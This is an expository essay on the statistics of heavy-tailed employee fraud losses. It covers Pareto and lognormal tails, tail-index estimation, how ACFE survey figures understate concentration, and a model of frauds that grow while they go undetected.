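# Heavy-Tailed Losses from Employee Misconduct and the Limits of the Average

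## Heavy-tailed losses and what they do to an average

Employee misconduct is any deliberate act by a worker that breaks the employer's rules or the law and causes a loss. Examples range from a padded expense claim to a concealed trading position that ruins a bank. The term is broader than occupational fraud, which means using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. A technician who wipes a database out of spite commits misconduct but not occupational fraud.

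Most of the misconduct that employers detect costs them little, and a small share of cases seems to account for most of the money lost. This makes the average loss per employee hard to interpret, because almost every worker costs less than the average and the rare disaster costs vastly more. A firm that carefully calculates the average from its own books may also get it badly wrong, even if its records are accurate.

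### Some vocabulary

Frequency is how often losses occur, and severity is how large each one is. If a shop with 200 workers has ten thefts in a year, nine of $100 and one of $9,100, the frequency is ten a year. The mean severity, which is total losses divided by the number of cases, is $1,000, though no single theft was close to that amount. The median severity, which is the middle value when the cases are ranked by size, is $100. The loss rate divides total losses by a measure of exposure, such as employees, revenue or tasks, and is $50 per worker in this example.

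Whether a gap like that matters depends on how quickly large values become improbable. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman notes that the tallest adult on record was 4.8 times the height of the shortest, while the largest American town has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest. The average population of a town is therefore not informative in the way that average height is.

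In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of very large values falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution. If losses followed an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000, about one in 22,000 would exceed $100,000, and about one in 485 million would exceed $200,000. With a heavy tail, doubling the threshold might cut the probability only to a third of its previous value.

Two heavy-tailed distributions matter most for losses. The first is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If the median loss is $10,000 and one standard deviation on the log scale is a factor of ten, about two-thirds of losses lie between $1,000 and $100,000, and about one in 44 exceeds $1 million. The mean is finite, but at roughly $142,000 it is about fourteen times the median.

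The other shape is the Pareto, or power-law, tail. In its simplest form the chance that a loss X exceeds some size x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x at or above θ,

where θ is the smallest loss that the model covers and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With θ at $10,000 and α at 1.2, about 6.3% of losses exceed $100,000 and 0.4% exceed $1 million. Every tenfold step up in size divides the chance by the same number, about 16, however large the losses have already become.

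Expected shortfall is the average loss across a given percentage of outcomes, counted from the worst. For a firm with a hundred years of annual loss totals, the 5% expected shortfall is the average loss in its five worst years.

### Three claims about concentration

People who say that misconduct losses are "concentrated" may mean that a few incidents account for most of the money lost, that a few people cause most of the losses, or that senior people do. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

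A clerk who steals $1,000 a week for ten years causes 520 equal losses, so the $520,000 total is spread evenly across incidents but comes entirely from one person. A single $50 million loss caused by one employee is concentrated by both incident and person, but it is concentrated by person simply because one person caused the whole loss. This does not show that the employee differed from colleagues beforehand, would do it again, or could have been identified in advance. Researchers would have to follow individuals over time to establish any of that.

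When losses are broken down by seniority, the group with the highest loss per person may not have the highest total. If ten managers cost an average of $100,000 each and 990 other staff cost $5,000 each, a manager is on average twenty times as costly as anyone else, yet managers account for only about 17% of the total. A median loss per case, sorted by rank, can support the claim that managers cause larger losses, but not that they cause most of the losses, because it leaves out how often people of each rank offend and how many of them there are.

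### How much the top holds

For a pure Pareto distribution the share of the total that sits in the largest fraction p of losses follows in a few lines. The size that only a fraction p of losses exceed is θ × p^(−1/α). The average of all losses above any threshold is that threshold times α/(α − 1). The mean of the whole distribution is θ times the same factor. Multiply the average of the top losses by p, divide by the overall mean, and what remains is

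share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α), for α above 1.

| Tail index α | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 20% | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 46% | 76% | 3.4 |
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% | 4.0 |
| 1.1 | 66% | 86% | 5.9 |

The fourth row is the 80/20 rule, which comes from Vilfredo Pareto's observation that a fifth of the population owned four-fifths of the land in Italy. An 80/20 split does not by itself imply a Pareto tail. A lognormal whose standard deviation on the natural-log scale is about 1.68 also gives exactly 80/20, but its top 1% holds 26% of the total, compared with 53% for the Pareto. Hippeläinen (2026), in *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule*, treats contributions as a curve ranked from largest to smallest, and gets splits near 80/20 even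 from exponential and normal curves.

Measured shares also tend to be too low. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated Pareto samples with α at 1.1, for which the true share of the top 1% is 66%. In samples of 1,000, the measured share averaged 41%, with a median of 37%. Samples of 100 million still gave only 61%. The measured share is low because the losses that would raise it are mostly too rare to have occurred yet. So if the top 1% of a thousand recorded cases account for 40% of the money lost, the true share could be much higher.

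The formula applies only when α is above 1, because otherwise the mean is infinite and a share of it is undefined. Losses can be divided into bands of θ to 2θ, 2θ to 4θ, and so on. Losses in each band are twice as large as those in the band below, and their probability is smaller by a factor of 2^α, so each band contributes 2^(1 − α) times as much to the mean as the one below. At α = 2 the contributions halve with each band and their sum is finite. At α = 1 every band contributes the same amount, and below 1 the contributions grow, so the sum over infinitely many bands is infinite.

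Any actual list of losses has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, this average swings enormously from one sample to another and is no guide to what the next sample will give. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) defend such models against the objection that the mean must be finite because the amount of money in the world is finite, so no loss can be infinite. They accept that money is finite, but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that imposing a ceiling on losses can give varying or misleading results.

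A small calculation supports them. Suppose losses start at $10,000 and α is 0.7. If no loss can exceed $1 billion, the mean is about $1.0 million. If the ceiling is $10 billion, the mean is about $2.1 million. Both means are finite, but they depend mainly on the modeller's guess about the worst possible case and very little on the recorded cases. Most of the estimates of α that Chen and Wang collect for the sizes of detected corporate frauds and for banks' operational losses (those from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events) are also below 1.

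### The average that a firm does not see

None of the trouble requires an infinite mean, or even a heavy tail in the technical sense. Suppose that each worker costs the employer $500 a year in petty misconduct, and that each also has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $50 million loss. The true mean is

$500 + (1/1,000 × $50,000,000) = $50,500 per worker per year.

Now take a firm with 100 workers. The chance that a given year passes without a large loss is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. In those years the firm's recorded average is $500, which is 1% of the true average of $50,500. In any other year, even one large loss raises the recorded average to $500,500, about ten times the true average, so no single year's records can produce the true figure.

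A longer record helps less than one might hope. Over ten years the firm accumulates 1,000 worker-years, but it still has about a 37% chance of no large loss. It has another 37% chance of exactly one, which by luck gives an average of exactly $50,500, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives an average of at least $100,500. The firm would need thirty years without a large loss to say with 95% confidence that the yearly risk per worker is below 1 in 1,000, and by then its staff, controls and business would all have changed.

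The tail contributes $50,000 of the $50,500 true mean, so it is wrong to describe the average as ignoring the tail, as people sometimes do. The observed mean, however, usually misses the tail. It is still unbiased in the textbook sense, because its average over all possible firms and years is exactly $50,500, but it is far too low for most firms and far too high for a few.

Cleaning the data makes the problem worse. Analysts often use a winsorized mean, an average taken after replacing the most extreme values with a less extreme cut-off value. Winsorizing the top 1% of worker-years here would give $500, even for an enormous data set with hundreds of large losses. Nassim Nicholas Taleb objects to the practice for this reason in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), though he agrees that outliers are worth checking for clerical errors. The $500 figure describes the ordinary worker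 well, but it is no good for setting a reserve or an insurance premium.

Expected shortfall measures the average loss in the worst cases, but it has to be estimated from the same records as the overall average. In the example, the worst 1% of worker-years cost about $5 million each on average. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) points out that expected shortfall does not exist when the mean is infinite. Even when the mean is finite, N observations cannot in general support an estimate for probabilities much smaller than about 1 in N, as *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows for Pareto models. For the firm with 1,000 worker-years, that limit is about 1 in 1,000, which is roughly where its large losses begin.

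If the tail is truly Pareto, there is also no fixed "large loss" to plan for. At α = 1.2, losses above $1 million average $6 million, and those above $10 million average $60 million. Heavier tails also require more data for a stable average. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations it takes to get an average as stable as that of 30 draws from a bell curve. A fairly mild Pareto tail, with α = 3, needs 543. An 80/20 Pareto needs more than a billion times as many as the bell curve, or over 30 billion, which is more than the number of employees in the world.

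### Estimating the tail index

If direct averaging fails, one can instead estimate the shape of the tail and calculate the mean from that. The standard tool for estimating the shape is the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975.

1. Sort the losses from largest to smallest.
2. Choose a number k of the largest losses to use, and take the next one down as the threshold.
3. Divide each of the k losses by the threshold and take the natural logarithm of the result.
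4. Average the k logarithms.
5. Take one divided by that average. This is the estimate of α.

In a heavy tail, the largest losses are many multiples of the threshold, so the logarithms of those multiples are large and α comes out small. Suppose the threshold is $1 million and the five losses above it are $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The logarithms average about 1.13, so α is about 0.88, which would imply an infinite mean. Without the $20 million case, the estimate rises to 1.5, with a mean only three times the threshold. If that one case had gone undetected or been settled quietly, the analyst would have concluded that the mean was finite.

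Five cases are far too few to estimate α. The standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of k, the number of tail losses used, so a hundred tail losses give α to within about 10%. Choosing k is harder. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) describes the trade-off. Too few losses make the estimate noisy, and too many bias it by including ordinary losses that do not belong to the tail. Analysts usually draw a Hill plot, which graphs the estimate against k, and look for a flat stretch. Chen and Wang mention a rule of thumb of using the top 1 to 5% of the data. It works well in their example of the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where the plot settles near 0.85, but they also cite stock data whose plot never settles.

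Automatic procedures have not removed the need for judgement. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) applied one to rainfall records, and it selected either the top 54 or the top 20 observations, depending on how the analyst restricted the search. The two estimates nearly agreed, which supports the rainfall result more than it supports the procedure. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) still calls the choice of k a "pervasive challenge".

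Once α has been estimated, the mean of a Pareto distribution can be calculated as θ × α/(α − 1). *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends this "plug-in" method because α carries information about losses too rare to have appeared yet. For war casualties, the method gives means more than three times the sample averages. The argument is good for moderately heavy tails, but when α is close to 1, small changes in α produce large changes in the mean. For example, a hundred tail cases might give an estimate of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.12. The mean is about 4 times θ if α is one standard error higher than the estimate, 13.5 times θ if it is one lower, and infinite if it is two lower. Unlike a $500 figure in a ledger, the plug-in mean at least makes this uncertainty visible.

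### Pareto or lognormal?

The Hill estimator returns a number for any data, whether or not the tail is Pareto. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) test the Pareto assumption. (Their exponent describes the probability density, so it is larger by 1 than the tail index used here.) They choose the threshold above which the data lie closest to the best-fitting power law. They then generate many artificial data sets from that power law and count how many stray from it at least as far as the real data do. If fewer than one in ten do, they reject the power law. Finally, they compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal by calculating which makes the observed data more probable.

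They first tried the method on artificial samples from known distributions. Samples of 100 observations or fewer passed as power laws whether they came from a power law, a lognormal or even an exponential. They then tested 24 real data sets that someone had suggested were power laws, including city sizes, deaths in terrorist attacks and the wealth of the richest Americans. Seventeen were consistent with a power law. But the lognormal could be ruled out in only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law fitted that one badly too. Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* were the only case they found truly convincing.

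A wide lognormal is hard to tell from a Pareto because their tails have similar shapes. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, a Pareto tail is a straight line and a lognormal bends downward, but when the lognormal is wide, the bend is so gentle that a short stretch looks straight. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) describes the lognormal as a Pareto whose exponent rises slowly with size, and argues that a good test can separate the two if the tail data span a factor of a hundred to a thousand in size. In small samples, the few points at the far end, where the bend would show, are the noisiest. Larger samples can mislead too. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) drew samples of different sizes from records of how far people travel, and found an apparent Pareto tail covering about 15% of the data at a few thousand points that had vanished by 10,000. Tests can also reject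 real power laws. In *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024), one method misclassified some lognormal samples as power laws, while another rejected a substantial share of true ones.

Taleb thinks the dispute matters little in practice, since a lognormal with a large spread behaves much like a power law in any sample of realistic size. Clauset and colleagues warn, however, that two curves that look identical within the range of the data can differ enormously beyond it.

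Suppose one model of losses is a lognormal with a median of $10,000 and a log-scale standard deviation of 2.5. A second model is identical up to $1 million but has a Pareto tail above that, with α of about 1.06 so that the probabilities of exceeding $1 million and $10 million match the lognormal's. In a file of 1,000 losses, both models predict about 33 above $1 million and about three above $10 million. Above $100 million, the lognormal predicts 0.11 losses and the Pareto 0.25, so most files would contain none under either model, and nobody could tell the two apart. Yet the mean loss is about $228,000 under the lognormal and about $650,000 with the Pareto tail, which also makes a loss above $1 billion ten times as likely.

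Taleb is right that the average in the file is untrustworthy under either model. But the estimate of the true average is nearly three times as large under one model as under the other, and a thousand cases are too few to choose between them.

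## Surveys of investigated fraud cases

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, produces what is probably the largest public collection of employee-fraud cases. Every two years it asks certified examiners to describe a case they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, all investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The survey covers only occupational fraud, not other misconduct such as sabotage.

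About 90% of the cases involve theft or misuse of the employer's assets, 45% involve corruption, such as bribery or kickbacks, and 6% involve falsified financial statements. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one fraud can involve several methods.

A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, half cost $104,000 or less, and three-quarters cost $600,000 or less. Twenty percent cost at least $1 million. The mean loss was $1,457,000, fourteen times the median, and fewer than one case in five cost that much.

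### The costliest fifth

ACFE does not publish the largest cases' share of total losses, but its quartiles are enough to calculate a minimum. This minimum assumes that every case below $1 million caused the largest loss its band allows.

| Loss | Share of cases | Most that the band can add to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $22,000 | 25% | $5,500 |
| $22,000 to $104,000 | 25% | $26,000 |
| $104,000 to $600,000 | 25% | $150,000 |
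| $600,000 to $1 million | 5% | $50,000 |
| All cases below $1 million | 80% | about $232,000 |

The rest of the $1,457,000 must come from the cases at $1 million or more. The costliest fifth of cases therefore accounted for at least about 84% of the reported loss, at an average of at least $6.1 million each. The half with the smallest losses accounted for at most 2%.

Losses are also concentrated within single types of fraud, so the overall concentration is not only a result of mixing large frauds with small ones. The same method shows that the costliest quarter of billing schemes, in which an employee gets the employer to pay false or inflated invoices, caused at least 83% of the losses from such schemes. Even for padded expense claims, where the mean loss is only $113,000, the costliest quarter caused at least 68%.

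The result is also stable over time. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) covered 1,921 cases, with loss quartiles of $25,000, $145,000 and $750,000 and a mean loss of $1,662,000. Losses were $1 million or more in 22% of cases. The median loss fell by 28% between the two editions, but cases of $1 million or more made up at least 84% of total losses in both.

### Rank, tenure and accomplices

The 2026 tables also give the number of cases and the mean loss for different kinds of perpetrator. Multiplying the two gives each group's total loss, and from that its share of the losses.

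| Perpetrator | Cases | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of cases | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 838 | $52,000 | $890,000 | 42% | 24% |
| Manager | 845 | $125,000 | $1,183,000 | 42% | 32% |
| Owner or executive | 333 | $475,000 | $4,198,000 | 17% | 44% |
| Under 1 year's tenure | 212 | $50,000 | $674,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 1–5 years | 929 | $100,000 | $1,042,000 | 45% | 32% |
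| 6–10 years | 474 | $138,000 | $1,870,000 | 23% | 29% |
| Over 10 years | 439 | $200,000 | $2,380,000 | 21% | 34% |
| One perpetrator | 1,050 | $55,000 | $696,000 | 51% | 24% |
| Two | 373 | $125,000 | $1,490,000 | 18% | 18% |
| Three or more | 631 | $324,000 | $2,798,000 | 31% | 58% |

Owners and executives committed about 17% of the frauds and caused about 44% of the losses. People with more than ten years' tenure committed about 21% of the frauds and caused about 34% of the losses. Neither group caused most of the losses, but both would if defined more broadly. If managers count as senior along with owners and executives, senior people committed 58% of the frauds and caused 76% of the losses. People with more than five years' tenure committed 44% of the frauds and caused 63% of the losses.

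Conspiracies of three or more people are the only group in the table that caused more than half of the loss. The 2024 edition has the same pattern. Owners and executives caused 49% of the losses, people with over ten years' tenure 38%, and groups of three or more 63%.

Medians exaggerate the gap between ranks. The median fraud by an owner or executive cost nine times as much as the median fraud by an employee, but the mean was only 4.7 times as high, because a few employees caused enormous losses. Within each group, the costliest quarter of cases accounts for at least 90% of losses from employees and at least 78% of losses from owners and executives. Losses are therefore about as concentrated within each rank as they are overall, and a firm that watched only its executives would still be exposed to very large losses from ordinary staff.

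Frauds that last longer cost more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months, which make up a third of the cases. It was $100,000 for those lasting seven to twelve months, $250,000 for those lasting two to three years, and $1,115,000 for the 5% that lasted more than five years. ACFE does not report mean losses by duration, so each group's share of the total loss cannot be calculated.

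Frauds by senior perpetrators cause larger losses partly because they last longer. The median fraud ran for 8 months if the perpetrator was an employee, 14 if a manager and 23 if an owner or executive. Dividing median loss by median duration gives about $6,300 a month for employees and $20,700 for owners and executives. Frauds by owners and executives therefore lasted 2.9 times as long as those by employees and cost 3.3 times as much per month, which makes their median loss a little over nine times as large. Longer duration accounts for about as much of that gap as faster theft does.

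Frauds involving more people cost more because they took money faster. The median duration was 12 months whether one person, two people, or three or more took part. ACFE suggests that accomplices help each other get around controls, but it is also possible that larger schemes need more people. The survey data do not show which explanation is right.

Rank, tenure, age and the duration of the fraud are related. Someone with twenty years' service is more likely to be a manager, to be over fifty, and to have had time for a long fraud. The report does not separate these effects. One of its charts breaks down losses by both gender and rank, and it shows how misleading a single breakdown can be. Across all cases, the median loss was $125,000 for men and $90,000 for women. Among employees the figures were $55,000 and $50,000, while among owners and executives they were $500,000 and $200,000. Women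 made up 36% of the employees but 21% of the owners and executives, so part of the overall gap comes from rank. The published tables do not allow the same check for tenure and rank.

The seniority gap also varies a good deal by region. In Sub-Saharan Africa, which supplied 397 cases, the 2026 medians for the three ranks all lie between $78,000 and $135,000, whereas those in the 2020 edition ranged from $40,000 to $979,000. Only about 55 of the region's cases in each edition involved owners or executives, and with losses this uneven, even the median of 55 cases is not very reliable.

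The survey does not follow individuals, so it provides little evidence on whether a few people cause most of the losses. It found that 88% of the perpetrators had never been charged with or convicted of fraud, and that 85% had no known history of discipline for it. Most may have been first-time offenders, but the figures could also reflect employers quietly letting repeat offenders resign.

### Which frauds reach the survey

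Each respondent describes only the largest fraud that he or she investigated in the period, so the survey omits smaller ones by design. About 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in two years, and 41% had investigated five or fewer. Even using the lowest number in each of ACFE's brackets gives an average of about nine frauds per respondent, so the survey includes at most about one in nine of the frauds they investigated.

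To see how this affects the median, suppose examiners handle ten frauds each and report only the largest. Half of the reported cases would then lie above the 93rd percentile of all the frauds they handled. The $104,000 median is therefore a median of large cases, and the typical investigated fraud must be much smaller. Losses are also probably more concentrated than the survey results indicate. Adding the missing cases would make the list many times longer without adding much to the total loss, so the top fifth of the longer list would probably account for more than 84% of the total.

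ACFE accepts a case only if the investigation is complete and the examiner is reasonably sure who committed the fraud, which may exclude some of the largest and most complex frauds. It could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The survey also omits undetected frauds, some of which are still growing.

The survey has one advantage over public records because respondents do not name the perpetrator or the victim. Employers had referred only 54% of the 2026 cases to law enforcement, and 35% of those that made no referral cited fear of bad publicity. In the 2024 edition, the median loss was $250,000 in cases that employers referred and $63,000 in cases that they did not. Court files would therefore omit nearly half of these frauds, mostly the smaller ones.

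For financial statement fraud, respondents to the ACFE survey report the gross amount of the misstatement rather than the loss, because the damage spreads across shareholders, lenders and others and is very hard to add up. A company that books $10 million of fictitious sales enters the survey as a $10 million loss, even if nobody took any money. The mean for these cases is $13.9 million, compared with $1.2 million for theft and misuse of assets. This measure probably inflates the figures for senior people in particular, because false statements feature in 20% of the cases from executive and upper management but only 2% of those from customer service.

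### The clipped mean

The published mean of $1,457,000 is winsorized. ACFE clips the losses at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which lowers about 60 of the largest. It does this partly for confidentiality, since readers might recognise a very large case, but these cases also contribute the most to the total.

The unclipped mean is not public. A lognormal curve can roughly illustrate what the clipping removes, but it does not estimate the real figure.

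1. The upper quartile is $600,000/$104,000, or 5.77, times the median. The natural logarithm of 5.77 is 1.75.
2. On a bell curve the upper quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation on the log scale, σ, is 1.75/0.674, or about 2.6.
3. The mean of a lognormal is the median times e^(σ²/2). Here that is $104,000 × 29, or about $3.0 million.
4. The 97.5th percentile is the median times e^(1.96σ), or about $17 million. Replacing everything above it with $17 million lowers the mean to about $1.2 million.

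The curve fits the other published figures reasonably well. Its lower quartile is $18,000, compared with $22,000 in the survey, and it puts 19% of cases above $1 million, compared with 20% in the survey. Its clipped mean of $1.2 million is fairly close to the published $1,457,000. If real losses follow this curve, clipping removes about 60% of the mean. However, the unclipped mean is very sensitive to σ, and would be $2.4 million with a σ of 2.5 and $4.0 million with a σ of 2.7.

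The curve also suggests that the 84% figure understates the concentration. Under the curve, cases below $1 million add about $128,000 to the mean, rather than the $232,000 allowed in the earlier calculation. That would raise the costliest fifth's share of the published total to about 91%. Without any clipping, the share would be about 96%.

The ACFE changed its clipping rule, which allows a test on real data. *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016) and *Report to the Nations* (2018) clipped only the top and bottom 1%, while *2020 Report to the Nations* (2020) and the later editions clipped 2.5% at each end. The last column of the table repeats the calculation that gave 84%.

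| Edition | Clipped at each end | Median | Mean | Cases at $1 million or more | Their minimum share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1% | $150,000 | $2.7 million | 23% | 90% |
| 2018 | 1% | $130,000 | $2.75 million | 22% | 91% |
| 2020 | 2.5% | $125,000 | $1.51 million | 21% | 85% |
| 2024 | 2.5% | $145,000 | $1.66 million | 22% | 84% |
| 2026 | 2.5% | $104,000 | $1.46 million | 20% | 84% |

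Between 2018 and 2020 the mean fell by 45%, while the median fell by 4% and the share of cases above $1 million hardly changed. Most of the drop in the mean probably came from the new rule rather than from the largest frauds becoming less costly. Even the 2018 mean is too low, because ACFE left out a few cases so large that including them might have identified them. ACFE said the true total for that edition was "significantly higher" than the $7.1 billion it reported.

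The new rule would cut the mean of a lognormal with a σ of 2.6 by about a quarter, but the actual fall was much larger. A Pareto tail fits the fall better. If losses above $1 million have a tail index α of 0.67, the clipped mean is about $2.75 million under the 2018 rule and about $1.5 million under the 2020 rule, almost exactly the published figures. The same α gives a mean within about 3% of the published one for 2024 and 2026, but about 10% too high for 2016.

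An α of 0.67, which would make the true average infinite, is in line with most of the estimates that Chen and Wang collected for detected corporate frauds. Reporting only the largest case should not matter much, because picking the largest of ten frauds makes very large losses of any given size about ten times as likely, which leaves α unchanged.

Still, this evidence is weak because the value of 0.67 was chosen to fit the means, each edition covers different cases, and gross misstatements are mixed in with real losses. Under this model, the 2018 cut-off would be about $100 million, and the published averages contain no information about the size of losses above it. The lognormal has a mean of $3 million and the Pareto an infinite one, but ACFE withholds the losses that might show which distribution fits better.

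Losses are almost certainly clipped separately within each group, because a single cut-off high enough to allow the $13.9 million mean for false financial statements would push the overall mean above $1,457,000. This makes the shares by rank and tenure approximate, including the 44% for owners and executives. The true shares could be higher or lower, depending on which groups the largest clipped losses belong to.

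### Medians, means and the loss per worker

Almost all of ACFE's headline figures are medians. In 2016 ACFE explained that extremely large cases "skew the mean losses disproportionately upward", so the median better represents a typical fraud. ACFE's *What We Do Know About the Cost of Fraud* gives the same reason, and the 2026 edition adds that the median is more conservative. But an employer who set a reserve by multiplying the expected number of frauds by the median loss of $104,000 would cover only about 7% of the published total.

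Neither figure is a loss per employee. Calculating that would require the number of people who worked at the victim organisations and at all the organisations with no fraud to report, which the survey does not collect. The survey also cannot show whether executives or long-serving staff are more likely than other people to commit fraud, because it does not count the people who committed none.

The one figure in the reports that resembles a loss rate is the examiners' estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, which ACFE converts into more than $5.5 trillion worldwide. The 2024 edition applied the same 5% to a gross world product of $101 trillion, which gives about $5 trillion, and put the global workforce at 3.55 billion. That works out to about $1,400 per worker per year.

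The 5% is the median answer to a question about what examiners believe a typical organisation loses, and none of the investigated cases went into it. In 2018 ACFE called it "only a general estimate" based on their opinions. It has some outside support from *The Financial Cost of Fraud 2015*, a review by Jim Gee and Mark Button cited in the 2016 edition, which arrived at an average of 5.6% from other organisations' calculations. But the $1,400 would be wrong even if the 5% were exactly right, because it was calculated from the world's gross product rather than its organisations' revenue, which counts the same goods again each time one firm sells them to another.

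## Accounting misstatements and a model of how frauds grow

A company that discovers serious errors in its published accounts has to issue a correction, called a restatement. This shows how much the company had overstated its profits. Restatements cover only false accounts, and a false profit is not the same as money lost. But their individual amounts are public, unlike those in the fraud survey, so researchers can fit a curve directly to the cases instead of inferring it from quartiles.

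Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, used 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 in the commercial database Audit Analytics. Many restatements correct honest mistakes, so they looked for signs of intent: a finding of fraud, an investigation by the board or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or errors in a company's core accounts. They kept only misstatements that raised profits, at companies with more than $1 million in assets.

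The size of each fraud was the total overstatement of earnings over the whole episode, divided by the company's assets before the fraud began. A company with $200 million in assets that overstated its profits by $4 million, $6 million and $10 million in successive years would have a fraud of size 0.1. The estimated tail index was 0.65, low enough for the mean to be infinite. The largest 20% of misstatements made up 92.0% of the total misstated amount.

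Statistical tests could not reject a power law, but a lognormal distribution might fit just as well, as Clauset and colleagues warn. A lognormal with a log-scale standard deviation of about 2.25 would give the same 92.0% share, but its mean would be finite, about twelve times the median. The evidence for the concentration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an infinite mean.

The 0.65 index describes fraud relative to assets, though Chen and Wang list it simply as the index for detected fraud sizes in firms. A company with $2 million in assets that invents $10 million of profit counts as a fraud of size 5, while one with $100 billion in assets that invents $10 billion counts as 0.1. The extreme cases may therefore include many tiny companies. The index is also very close to the 0.67 that fits the survey averages, but this is partly a coincidence because those averages are in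 dollars.

### Learning from the absence of detection

Cheynel and colleagues wanted to explain why very large frauds are so common despite the heavy penalties for them. Their model has a manager and a monitor.

1. The manager gains from inflating earnings, but does not know how good the monitor is. An effective monitor can detect fraud and impose a penalty that rises more than proportionally with its size. An ineffective monitor catches nothing.
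2. The manager begins with a small fraud, which brings some private gain and also tests the monitor.
3. If nothing happens, the manager becomes less confident that the monitor is effective, because an ineffective monitor was more likely to miss the fraud.
4. With less to fear, the manager commits a larger fraud next time, and the cycle repeats.
5. Effective monitors catch these frauds at different ages. They catch most of them early, while they are small, but a few survive long enough to become enormous.

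A simplified example with invented numbers, separate from the paper's own model, shows how a change in belief can drive the size of the fraud. Suppose the manager starts out 80% sure that the monitor is effective, and an effective monitor has a 30% chance of catching a fraud in any year. The initial odds that the monitor is effective are 4 to 1, and by Bayes' rule each year without detection multiplies those odds by 0.7. Suppose also that the manager looks only one year ahead, and that the gain from a year's fraud is proportional to its size and the penalty to the square of its size. The most profitable size is then inversely proportional to the manager's perceived risk of detection.

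| Quiet years so far | Manager's belief that the monitor is effective | Perceived risk of detection in the next year | Size of fraud (first year = 1) | Chance that an effective monitor misses the fraud for this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% | 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% | 8 | 2.8% |
| 15 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 43 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 251 | 0.08% |

The fraud doubles in the first five years, but between the fifteenth and the twentieth it grows almost sixfold. The chance of lasting that long falls by the same factor, so the sizes of detected frauds have a Pareto tail with an index of about 1. The index depends on how steeply the penalty rises. In this illustration it equals the penalty's exponent minus 1, so an exponent of 1.65 instead of 2 would give an index of 0.65.

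### From steady growth to a Pareto tail

An even simpler illustration leaves out the manager's choices, which determine how the fraud grows in the paper's model. Suppose a fraud starts at size S, grows at a constant rate g, and is detected at a constant rate h per year, whatever its size.

After t years the fraud has reached S × e^(gt), and the chance that nobody has yet detected it is e^(−ht). To exceed some size x, it must survive for the ln(x/S)/g years that it takes to grow that large. So

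P(X > x) = e^(−h × ln(x/S)/g) = (S/x)^(h/g).

This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of h/g. *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails* (Beare and Toda, 2017) traces the result, which is much older than its use for fraud, to a 1957 paper by Wold and Whittle about the growth of fortunes.

The table below compares two growth rates for frauds that start at $10,000. In both cases h is 0.3, so a fraud has about a 26% chance of being detected in any year.

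| | g = 0.2 | g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 22% | 49% |
| Tail index, h/g | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Median size at detection | $15,900 | $25,200 |
| Mean size at detection | $30,000 | Infinite |
| Years needed to reach $1 million | 23 | 11.5 |
| Share of frauds above $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32 |
| Share of frauds above $10 million | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 178 |

The typical fraud is similar in the two columns, but frauds above $10 million are 178 times as common in the second. The mean becomes infinite once growth is at least as fast as detection, because the surviving frauds then grow at least as fast as their number shrinks. The same is true if growth is random. In the random-growth formula that Beare and Toda review, volatility changes the tail index, but the index still falls to 1 when average growth equals the stopping rate.

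Persistent growth can matter more to the tail than fast average growth. When Beare and Toda modelled the populations of Japanese municipalities with growth that was independent from one period to the next, they got a tail index of 8 or 9, while the actual index was about 1.3. A model in which municipalities could stay in a fast-growing or slow-growing state came close to the actual figure. Similarly, a few frauds that grow quickly for years could produce a heavy tail even if most frauds hardly grow.

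For an index of 0.65, g must be about 1.5 times h. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Everlasting Fraud* that fraud-related restatements cover eight quarters on average. If frauds last that long, h is about 0.5 a year and g about 0.77, so a fraud would have to more than double every year. Slower growth would be enough if frauds begin before the restated period, because they would then last longer.

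### Tenure, authority and early detection

An employee's fraud cannot have lasted longer than the employee has worked for the employer. With g at 0.4, a fraud that starts at $10,000 reaches about $22,000 after two years and about $30 million after twenty. Long-serving staff would therefore cause the largest losses even if they were no more dishonest than anyone else. But among frauds that lasted equally long, tenure should make little difference. We cannot test this with the fraud survey because it does not break down losses by tenure and duration together.

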